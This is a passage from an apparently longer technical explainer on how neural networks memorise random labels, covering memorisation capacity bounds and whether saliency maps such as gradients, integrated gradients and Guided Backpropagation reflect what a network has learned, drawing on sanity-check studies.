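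Crowding is harder to avoid. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and $a$ has length one, the projections of 50,000 cropped pictures lie within an interval of length 48.5 at most. The average gap between neighbours is less than 0.001, and an output that switches between +1 and −1 across such a gap has a slope of over 2,000. A tiny change to the picture along $a$ can therefore change its class.

Bubeck and colleagues measured a network's size by its total weight. Each hidden unit contributes the size of its output weight times the Euclidean length of the vector of its incoming weights and threshold. They proved that for some sets of $n$ examples, every two-layer ReLU network that comes even moderately close to the labels has a total weight of at least $\sqrt{n}/8$. In the proof, the labels are coin flips. A network that fits them must correlate with them, so at least one unit's correlation,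 relative to its size, must be as large as the network's correlation divided by its total weight. But the best correlation that any unit of size one can have with $n$ coin flips is, on average, at most about $2\sqrt{n}$, so the network needs many units or large ones. On random data, their version of Baum's construction has more than $n$ times the minimum total weight. They also give a construction that comes close to the minimum, although it fits the labels only approximately.

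### Does training find such weights?

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that stochastic gradient descent will find them. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, treat these as separate questions and remark that training is unlikely to produce the network that Bubeck and colleagues constructed.

Montanari and Zhong studied two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the weights move only slightly from their random starting values and the output is nearly a linear function of them. Fitting $n$ labels then means solving $n$ linear equations with as many unknowns as there are weights, which gradient descent can do if the equations don't contradict one another. They showed that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and any labels, the equations are almost always consistent once the number of weights exceeds $n$ by a logarithmic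 factor. An earlier guarantee for gradient descent required on the order of $n^2$ weights, or about 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. In a simulation with 20 input features, the training error dropped sharply to zero as the number of weights passed the number of examples. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) cites a comparable result for deep networks, which requires the number of weights to be much larger than $n$ but no longer a high power of it.

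The weights of real networks often move further from their starting values than the lazy regime allows, so this explanation is only partial. It still shows that ordinary computation can find a fit without relying on luck.

Training also selects among the possible fits. Zhang and colleagues show this for a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with more features than examples, where infinitely many choices of $w$ fit the labels. Each step of stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of one training input to $w$, so if $w$ starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Substituting this sum into the $n$ fitting equations leaves $n$ unknowns, the $\alpha_i$. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, the equations have only one solution, which gives the shortest $w$ that fits the labels. No such rule selects network A or network B,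 because whoever applies the recipe chooses $a$.

The shortest solution does not always predict best. In the paper's example on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the solution had a length of about 220 on the raw images and 390 after a filtering step, but the longer solution made half as many test errors.

### How few weights are enough?

For a long time, every construction needed a number of weights at least proportional to the number of examples, $n$. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced this to about $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors and the $d$ weights that read the input. Their network is 12 units wide and roughly $\sqrt{n}$ layers deep. It works for labels from a fixed list of classes and requires inputs to be at least some distance $\delta$ apart.

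The trick is to store many labels in the digits of one number. The four points from before can illustrate it. Double the direction of network A to $a = (2, 4)$, so that the projections become 2, 4, 6 and 8, and write label +1 as the digit 1 and label −1 as 0. Split the points into two blocks of two. For each block, write the projections in binary one after another and read the result as a single integer, then do the same with the labels:

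| Block | Projections | Position code | Labels | Label code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 0010 0100 = 36 | 1, 0 | 10 = 2 |
| 2 | 6, 8 | 0110 1000 = 104 | 0, 1 | 01 = 1 |

Given the point (1, 1), the network calculates the projection 6, which lies in the second block, and looks up the codes 104 and 1. The deep part then extracts the binary digits of 104 four at a time and compares each group with 6. The first group matches, so the network returns the first digit of the label code, 0, which stands for −1. With $n$ examples in about $\sqrt{n}$ blocks of about $\sqrt{n}$ examples each, the network needs to store only two integers per block, and it can read them by repeating the same few units layer after layer.

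These integers are very long, and Vardi and colleagues proved that they have to be. A network with about $\sqrt{n}$ weights that memorises $n$ arbitrary labels must have weights of about $\sqrt{n}$ bits each. For CIFAR-10, random labels for the 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits. Spread over $\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 224$ weights, that is about 740 bits per weight. Ordinary software stores a weight in 32 bits or fewer, and the measured capacities of trained language models were below 4 bits per weight. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training could ever find such a network.

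Networks this small can also fail on new examples when there is a real rule to learn. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed that for almost any well-separated source of data, some network with about $\sqrt{n}$ weights fits the whole training set but fails to generalise. They also showed that for any fixed width, there are data with more input features than the width for which every memorising network of that width fails to generalise, however many examples it has fitted.

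### Width, depth and the price of exact numbers

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out which shapes of network are large enough. Let $W$ be the width, $L$ the number of hidden layers and $C$ the number of classes. For inputs in a ball of radius one and a fixed number of features, their networks memorise any $n$ labels with

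$$W^2 L^2 \log W \;\leq\; \text{constant} \times n \left( \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \log C \right).$$

If the distance $\delta$ between inputs isn't extremely small, this comes to $W L \approx \sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithms. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound. A network of this shape has about $W^2 L$ weights, so a deeper, narrower network needs fewer of them. Ignoring constants, a million examples require the product of width and depth to be about 1,000. A single layer of 1,000 units has around a million weights, ten layers of 100 units have 100,000, and a hundred layers of 10 units have 10,000.

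The saving disappears if the labels can be any real numbers in an interval. The condition is then $W^2 L \geq \text{constant} \times n$, so the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to $n$, whatever the network's shape. If the $n$ inputs are fixed and the $p$ weights vary, the list of $n$ outputs traces out a set with at most $p$ dimensions. The possible lists of real-valued labels fill an $n$-dimensional cube, so $p$ must be at least $n$, just as a smooth curve, which has one dimension, can't fill a square. This limit doesn't apply to class labels because there are only $C^n$ ways to assign them, and a few weights with many digits can encode a choice from a finite set.

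By the same argument, Theorem 1 uses only about twice the minimum number of weights when $d$ is small compared with $n$. It covers real-valued targets, and a network needs at least $n$ weights to fit arbitrary real values, while the theorem uses $2n + d$. If approximate outputs are good enough, fewer weights are again sufficient. Vardi and colleagues note that one can cut the interval into pieces of length $\varepsilon$ and treat each piece as a class. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the number of weights then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

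The distance between inputs matters for a similar reason. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that when $\delta$ is exponentially small in $n$, the number of weights must again be proportional to $n$. Yang and Yang note that this holds even with two classes. To tell such inputs apart in the digit scheme, each example would need a position code whose number of digits is proportional to $n$.

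These are all worst-case results, which hold for any labels on any permitted inputs. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, asked instead how large a network one particular data set needs. They cover each of two classes with balls that stay clear of the other class, using large balls far from the boundary and small ones near it. The size of the network then depends on the number and size of the balls, not directly on the number of examples. With true labels, a few large balls are often enough, because similar pictures tend to share a class. Random labels presumably require smaller balls, since a picture's nearest neighbours are as likely to be in the other class as in its own. In the extreme case, every example needs its own ball, and the number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of examples.

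Most of this theory is about fully connected networks, whereas three of the five networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments were convolutional. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, found only one earlier theoretical result on how much convolutional networks can memorise. Some convolutional networks can't fit every labelling, however large they are, because their output stays the same when a picture shifts sideways or up and down, so they can't give different labels to a picture and a shifted copy. The paper proves that a large enough network of this kind can fit the labels for two classes of pictures that are not shifted copies of each other, and gives a randomised procedure for building one.

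## Why does a saliency method return a map when there was nothing to learn?

An attribution method returns a score for every input feature because its formula works on almost any function. Integrated gradients, for instance, needs a function that is continuous and has a derivative nearly everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that networks built from ReLUs and pooling layers (layers that summarise small regions, often by taking the maximum) meet this condition. They meet it even when the training labels are random, so the formula still returns scores, and it has no special output for a network that had nothing to learn.

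A gradient map is zero at every pixel only where the score is flat, so a blank map doesn't mean that there was nothing to learn. Because of completeness, integrated gradients can't all be zero if the score at the input differs from the score at the baseline. A network that has memorised "truck" for the bird photograph gives it a high truck score, presumably higher than the score for a black picture, in which case some pixels must receive credit. A map of tiny numbers can also look as vivid as a map of large ones when each map is rescaled to a fixed range for display, as Adebayo and colleagues do.

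### Two explanations of the same coin flips

Networks A and B, which reproduce the same four coin-flip labels using different directions $a$, are small enough to explain by hand. Both have the form $f(x) = g(a \cdot x)$, where $g$ turns a single number into the output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = a_i \, g'(a \cdot x),$$

so the gradient at every point is a multiple of $a$. At the point (1, 1) it is (6, 12) for network A and (6, 2) for network B. A's output is twice as sensitive to the second feature as to the first, and B's is three times as sensitive to the first as to the second.

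For integrated gradients, $a_i$ comes out of the integral, and what remains is the average slope of $g$ between the two projections:

$$\phi_i = \frac{a_i (x_i - x'_i)}{a \cdot (x - x')} \, \big( f(x) - f(x') \big),$$

as long as the denominator isn't zero. The fraction is feature $i$'s share of the change in output, and it contains no labels. If we kept $a$ and solved for new output weights to fit any other labels, true or random, each feature's share would stay exactly the same.

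Both networks output 0 at the baseline (0, 0), because none of their hidden units is active there, and both output −1 at (1, 1). The table gives each attribution as a pair, with the first feature's score first.

| Attribution at (1, 1) | Network A, $a = (1, 2)$ | Network B, $a = (3, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, 12) | (6, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | (−1/3, −2/3) | (−3/4, −1/4) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, −3/2) | (1/2, −3/2) |

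The integrated gradients add up to −1 in both columns, as they should, but a different feature matters more in each. Both are calculated correctly, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of $a$, which had nothing to do with the labels.

The Shapley values in the last row come from a version that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, in which features not yet revealed keep their baseline values. With two features, it needs only the outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 0, 1, −1 and −1 in both networks. The first feature's value is the average of $1 - 0$ and $-1 - (-1)$, which is ½, and the second's is the average of $-1 - 0$ and $-1 - 1$, which is −3/2. A and B therefore have the same Shapley values, but this is no evidence that either feature has anything to do with the labels, because three of the four outputs are labels chosen by coin flip that both networks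 had to match.

The result about shares holds for this construction but not for every trained network. In an ordinary network, training adjusts a separate direction for each hidden unit to fit the labels, so random labels can change the shares. The example proves only that a network can fit meaningless labels perfectly and still have tidy attributions that satisfy every equation the method guarantees.

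### Where the bird's outline comes from

The example has only two features, which can't form a picture, so it doesn't explain why the map for a memorised photograph of a bird should show the bird's outline. Several mechanisms can produce that outline, even if it has no connection to the label.

The simplest reason is that some methods multiply by the input. Gradient times input contains the factor $x_i$, and so do integrated gradients with a black baseline, where $x_i - x'_i = x_i$. A black pixel then gets a score of exactly zero, however strongly the network responds to changes in it. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, only the digit can get a nonzero score. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the input but replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the input still dominated the product, especially in sparse pictures such as the digits. For a linear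 model with random weights, integrated gradients similarly give a noisy copy of the input.

The problem also affects methods whose formulas include the input less explicitly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. Adebayo and colleagues note that one common variant of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

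Convolution makes edges appear in a saliency map even when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and an output that sums the results. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active positions. In a uniform area, nearby positions are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. It changes where the pattern of activity changes, which tends to happen at edges.

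A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. Take a row of pixels that are 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, and a filter with the arbitrary weights (−3, 1, 1). On either uniform stretch the weighted sum is negative (−0.2 or −0.8), so the ReLU is off. Only the two positions next to the edge have positive sums, 0.4 and 1.0. The gradient along the row is

$$\dots,\; 0,\; 0,\; -3,\; -2,\; 2,\; 1,\; 0,\; 0,\; \dots$$

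with the edge between −2 and 2. This network has learned nothing, and its saliency map is still a picture of the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in stacked convolutional layers, which seems plausible, but their calculation covers only one.

Guided Backpropagation goes further and partly redraws the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters. Consider a small patch $p$ of the picture and random filters $w_1, \dots, w_N$. Filter $k$ responds to the patch if $w_k \cdot p > 0$, so the filters that respond all lean towards $p$, while their components in other directions cancel on average. Let $v_k$ be the weight connecting filter $k$ at that position to the class score. Each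 method then gives the patch a sum over the filters that respond:

$$\text{gradient: } \sum_k v_k w_k, \qquad \text{Guided Backpropagation: } \sum_k \max(v_k, 0) \, w_k.$$

About half of the random $v_k$ are negative, so the terms of the gradient cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the terms with negative $v_k$. The remaining terms all point partly in the direction of the patch $p$, so their sum is approximately a multiple of $p$. Across all patches, these sums form an approximate copy of the picture, whichever class the user asks about.

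The copy depends on the filters being small, because a small patch needs fewer random filters to average out the noise. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters. A fully connected network would therefore not give the same sharp outline.

When a network is trained, Guided Backpropagation reproduces only part of the picture. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers, its maps showed fine detail when the weights were random, but dropped much of the background when the network was trained. Training affected which patches survived, mainly through the convolutional layers, but the selection was nearly the same for every class, so it is poor evidence of what matters for a particular class. Over 10,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation's maps for two randomly chosen classes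 differed far less than the gradient's did. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly did.

If this carries over to a network trained on random labels, Guided Backpropagation should produce roughly the same picture of a bird for the class "truck" as for the class "bird". The proof doesn't cover such a network, because its weights are no longer random. The VGG-16 experiments don't cover it either, since they used true labels.

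### Different starting weights give different maps

The plain gradient doesn't copy the picture like this, but it has a large random component of its own. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of the same classifier with different random starting weights. On a set of photographs in ten classes, all 30 had similar accuracy, between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each picture they calculated the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and took the ratio of their lengths:

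$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}.$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the differences between individual networks' maps are larger than the signal the maps share. For the gradient, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two image datasets. It was 0.58 to 0.74 for integrated gradients and 0.25 to 0.42 for SHAP. Only Grad-CAM ever exceeded 1, with ratios from 0.82 to 3.17 when applied to the top layers. In some examples, the maps of two equally accurate networks highlighted almost entirely different parts of the same photograph.

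Woerl and colleagues don't conclude that the individual maps are wrong. Two networks may rely on different features of a dog, and accurate maps should then differ between them, which may be why SHAP does so badly on this measure. But a single map is weak evidence about dogs. Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, which brings every method above 1. However, averaging can't remove an effect that all the networks share, so if every map partly copies a picture of a bird, the average will still show the bird.

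Gradient maps also highlight regions we know are useless. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) pasted a 10 by 10 block of random pixels over the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. The trained network's test accuracy barely changed, yet the gradient in that corner was consistently nonzero. Kim and colleagues attribute this noise to ReLU units, which pass on any feature that produces a positive total, whether or not it is relevant. Earlier researchers had suggested instead that scattered bright pixels might accurately show what a network relies on, or might result from abrupt changes in its gradient.

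They call such maps "untruthful", which seems too strong. In the experiment that measured attribution in the corner, every training picture had the same block, so the network could not learn from them to ignore changes to it. The gradient may have correctly measured a sensitivity that was useless for classifying.

### A good model can use a feature unrelated to the label

The random block did not help the network, but a feature can improve predictions even when it has no relation to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A reading of 140 means something different at age 30 than at 70, so a good model has to correct the reading for age, even though age alone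 does not predict the disease.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce this to two lines. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is a disturbance independent of it. The features are

$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

On its own, $x_2$ doesn't help predict $y$. But $x_1 - x_2 = y$, so a linear model with weights (1, −1) is always right. If $y = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, then $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3$ and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), which gives both features the same importance, and gradient times input is (4, −3).

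The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In a more general version, both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ also contains the label. The best possible classifier is then linear, with

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c \, s_1}{s_2}.$$

For $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the ratio is about −1.01, so the feature that looks useless has slightly more weight than the informative one. The ratio can be arbitrarily large in magnitude if $s_1$ is much larger than $s_2$. Wilming and colleagues analysed the common methods and found that the gradient, integrated gradients, two forms of SHAP and several others all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Using a simple model doesn't prevent this, since this one has only two weights and anyone can read them.

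It's debatable whether that score is a mistake. Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property, which requires that a feature get a non-zero score only if it is statistically related to the label. By that standard, crediting $x_2$ is wrong. Someone auditing the formula might reply that $x_2$ is half of it and that the model would do worse without it. But the output of $x_1 - x_2$ is always $y$, which is independent of $x_2$, so it isn't obvious even whether the model "uses" $x_2$.

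When labels are random, no pixel is related to the label except through coincidences in the training set. The association property therefore requires a blank map, and any map with a bright pixel violates it.

Some methods can return zeros. The pattern method, for example, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the two-line example, the covariance with the output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of this and similar methods to their use of the data as well as the model.

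The pattern method gives (0, 0) for both networks A and B on their four training points, because neither feature happens to be correlated with the labels there. This is partly luck, since twelve of the sixteen possible results of four coin flips would have given at least one feature a non-zero covariance with the labels. Chance correlations shrink as the number of examples grows, but a memorising network's output on new pictures is still a definite function of the pixels and may be correlated with them.

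### Cats, dogs and a watermark

A highlighted region could therefore be related to the class, or be a suppressor, or simply stand out in the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection by adding a pale, translucent logo near the top of some pictures:

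- Linked: the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Unlinked: it was on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- Absent: no picture had a watermark.

For each version they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five ways of splitting the data and five sets of starting weights.

The networks trained on the linked version clearly relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. That chance was 0.92 on test pictures with the same link and 0.79 on pictures without it. The networks trained on the unlinked version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture. So the two sets of networks had learned different things, and a useful explanation method ought to reveal the difference.

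The researchers then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to both. They took the absolute value of each score, then divided the average over the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that pixels in that area score, on average, twice as high as pixels in the whole picture. For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for the raw pixel values and for a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network.

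The ratio was typically around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, for every method and all three kinds of training. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains ($R^2 \times 100$). Deconvolution is related to Guided Backpropagation but checks only the sign of the backward signal, and Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate SHAP.

| Method | Watermark present in the test picture or not | Linked or unlinked in training | Linked, unlinked or absent in training |
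|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |
| Laplace filter | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values | 51% | 0% | 0% |

Whether the watermark was linked to the class explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance it received. This figure is a little smaller than it might be because the analysis pools pictures with and without the watermark, and that difference accounts for most of the variation. But the link still explained no more than about a tenth of the variation that the watermark's presence leaves unexplained in those two settings. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it was linked to the class, as expected, but the difference was far too small for anyone looking at a map to notice.

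The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, whereas suppression would have led to more importance in the unlinked setting. Suppression therefore can't be the main explanation, and novelty seems to play some part. Some of the importance may be justified, because the watermark must have affected these networks' scores. They performed slightly worse on watermarked pictures (0.87 on the unlinked test set, against 0.90 without watermarks). Still, the watermark received high importance in all three settings, and Clark and colleagues conclude that the main cause is salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the picture.

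They checked this by reversing the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and training new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did about equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients changed in the same way for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. Multiplication by the input would produce this change, since the watermark's pixels had become small numbers. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as did the edge filter, which isn't affected by the reversal.

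A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole pictures instead. Four of the five methods, all but Deconvolution, gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had been related to the class in training.

The study used only one type of network in each experiment and default settings for the methods, and discarding the signs may have removed some information about the class. All the networks also had real cats, dogs, animals or vehicles to learn about. But the study casts doubt on a well-known success for these methods. Researchers found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and concluded that the classifier was relying on it. The watermark was more common on the horse pictures, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that LRP would probably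 have highlighted it even if it had not been.

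## Do the maps change when true labels are replaced by random ones?

To test whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, researchers can explain the same picture using two networks, one trained on true labels and the other on random ones. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018. They took the idea of shuffling labels from Zhang and colleagues, but used it to test explanation methods rather than theories of generalisation. They also devised a faster test that uses an untrained network with random weights for the comparison.

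### Shuffling the labels

The data randomisation test used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. For each collection, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a perceptron on the true labels. They then trained networks of the same design on shuffled labels until these fitted more than 95% of the training set. The shuffled-label networks did no better than guessing on test pictures, so they had memorised their training labels. The researchers then compared the maps that the true-label and shuffled-label networks gave for the same test pictures.

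They illustrate the reasoning with a medical case. Suppose someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrains the network, and gets the same map as before. Then the map can't have explained anything about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The main measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which orders the pixels of each map by score and checks how well the two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and no two pixels in a map have the same score, then for $n$ pixels

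$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The researchers calculated it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score. This choice can change the result greatly. For example, if one network gave four pixels the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) and another gave them (4, 3, −2, −1), the correlation would be 0.2 with signs and 1 without them.

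### Replacing the weights

The parameter randomisation test needs no second round of training. Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network and replaced its weights with small random numbers. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and worked down to the input, computing a new map at each step. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were. They ran the test on the two small networks and on an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, randomising the Inception v3 in 17 steps.

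For the ImageNet maps, they added two measures that compare images rather than rankings. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two maps, and the other compares the directions of their edges. As a check, they compared real maps with pure noise, and all the measures gave scores close to zero.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
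| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's shape remains | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes visibly, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights were random. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture, changed substantially when the labels were random.

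The two methods in the third row gave contradictory results depending on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation on ImageNet fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, but without them it stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several more randomisation steps. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could easily mistake such maps from a random-label network for legitimate ones. Chaszczewicz (2023) interprets the pictures similarly in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writing that for most methods the maps of a digit 0 look sensible although the network can't classify new digits.

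In the clearest failure, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for the same network with random weights. The researchers also compared the ImageNet maps with the output of an edge detector, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most.

The paper's abstract describes some methods as independent of both the model and the data. The claim about the data seems too strong, because even Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly when the labels were random. The data randomisation test also covered only small greyscale pictures, mostly with black backgrounds, where multiplying by the input has its largest effect.

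### What it means to pass

The gradient passes both tests, but it still returns a map for the network that memorised random labels, and nothing marks that map as meaningless. The researchers could tell it apart from the map for the network trained on true labels because they had both and knew which network each came from. A user with one network and one map can't make this comparison.

The tests also evaluate methods, not individual explanations. A method that always outlines the object fails, but its map may happen to be right for a network that relies on the outline. A method that passes can still be wrong about a particular picture.

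A correct map can fail the data randomisation test. In network A, which fits four coin flips, the gradient at any point is a multiple of $a = (1, 2)$. At (1, 1) it is (6, 12). If we swap the labels +1 and −1 and solve for the weights again, the gradient becomes (−6, −12), and any other labels give another multiple of (1, 2). If we ignore signs, the second feature therefore ranks above the first whatever the labels are, unless the gradient is zero. Judged by this ranking, the gradient fails the test, although it describes each network exactly.

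Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests as checks to run before using a method. They hoped readers would see the paper as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Much of the later argument is about how far the tests support such verdicts.

### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers reported that integrated gradients hardly change when a network's weights are randomised. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped invent the method, defended it in *A Note About* and attributed the result to two choices in the analysis.

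The workshop analysis had ignored the signs of the values in the maps. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps of a trained and a randomised MNIST network fell to zero.

It had also counted black pixels, which always score zero when the baseline is black and so could not change. They make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation even if they have nothing else in common. Setting the same half of the positions to zero in two lists of random positive numbers raises their rank correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation without signs dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised. It went no lower because both maps still contain the input as a factor. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random numbers have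 an average correlation of 0.424.

This reply seems right about the numbers, but it doesn't solve the problem for viewers. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the picture, not the correlation, and they recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. They also point out that the map's scores add up to nearly zero after randomisation, because the network no longer gives the digit a high score, and that rescaling the map for display hides this. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal that a network was trained on random labels, at least on its training pictures, because such a network gives high scores to the labels it has memorised.

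Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested how much the input factor matters by removing it. For integrated gradients, this means dropping $(x_i - x'_i)$ from the formula and keeping only the integral. On an Inception network with random weights, removing the factor roughly halved the map's structural similarity to the original. They also repeated the data randomisation test on MNIST, where the maps from the random-label network still showed the digit with the factor included but looked random once it was removed.

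The factor hardly mattered for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients changed as soon as the top layer had random weights, both with and without the factor. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores over each list to get one score per word. They think positive and negative scores largely cancelled in this sum, and the lists have no visible structure like a digit's outline. The explanations also looked quite different after training on random labels. The researchers advise users to compute a map with and without the factor, which is an easy check to run on any network.

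### Does the failure belong to the method or the pictures?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, counter that MNIST and ImageNet pictures usually show one object in the middle. A trained network should respond to that object, and a random network may too, because nothing else is there. The two networks' maps can then be similar even if the method describes both networks correctly.

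They put this in terms of cause and effect. The question is whether replacing the model changes the map, but the choice of task affects both the trained model and the pictures used for the comparison. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the result. To remove its influence, they average over tasks. Let $S(x; M)$ be the map for picture $x$ and model $M$, let $M_t$ be a model trained on task $t$, and let $M'$ be a random model. The effect of training on the map is

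$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \, P(t \mid x),$$

where $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ comes from task $t$. The 2018 test corresponds to including only natural tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network must differ from that of a random one:

- Half digits: the network has to say whether the lower half of a digit is missing.
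- Digits with shapes: a picture contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learns to name the digit and another learns to name the shape.
- Paired photographs: a picture shows, for example, an espresso next to a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label.

Guided Backpropagation passed all three tests. In the pictures with shapes, it highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. In the paired photographs, it highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, which was right on about 77% of test pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

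Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but they don't overturn the finding of Nie and colleagues that its maps of ordinary photographs are nearly the same for every class. Averaging over tasks also makes the test very easy to pass, because a method needs only one suitable task on which its maps change. Yona and Greenfeld concede that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods, although they accept that a map independent of the model is useless for explaining it.

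They deal only with random weights, but the objection also applies to random labels. Nearly every MNIST picture has a black background, so a network that memorises shuffled labels has little except the digits' strokes to tell the pictures apart. A correct map should therefore highlight the strokes whether the labels are true or random. If the digit's shape is still visible in the map after the labels are randomised, that is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, though the shape can still mislead a viewer.

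### Noise gets a good score

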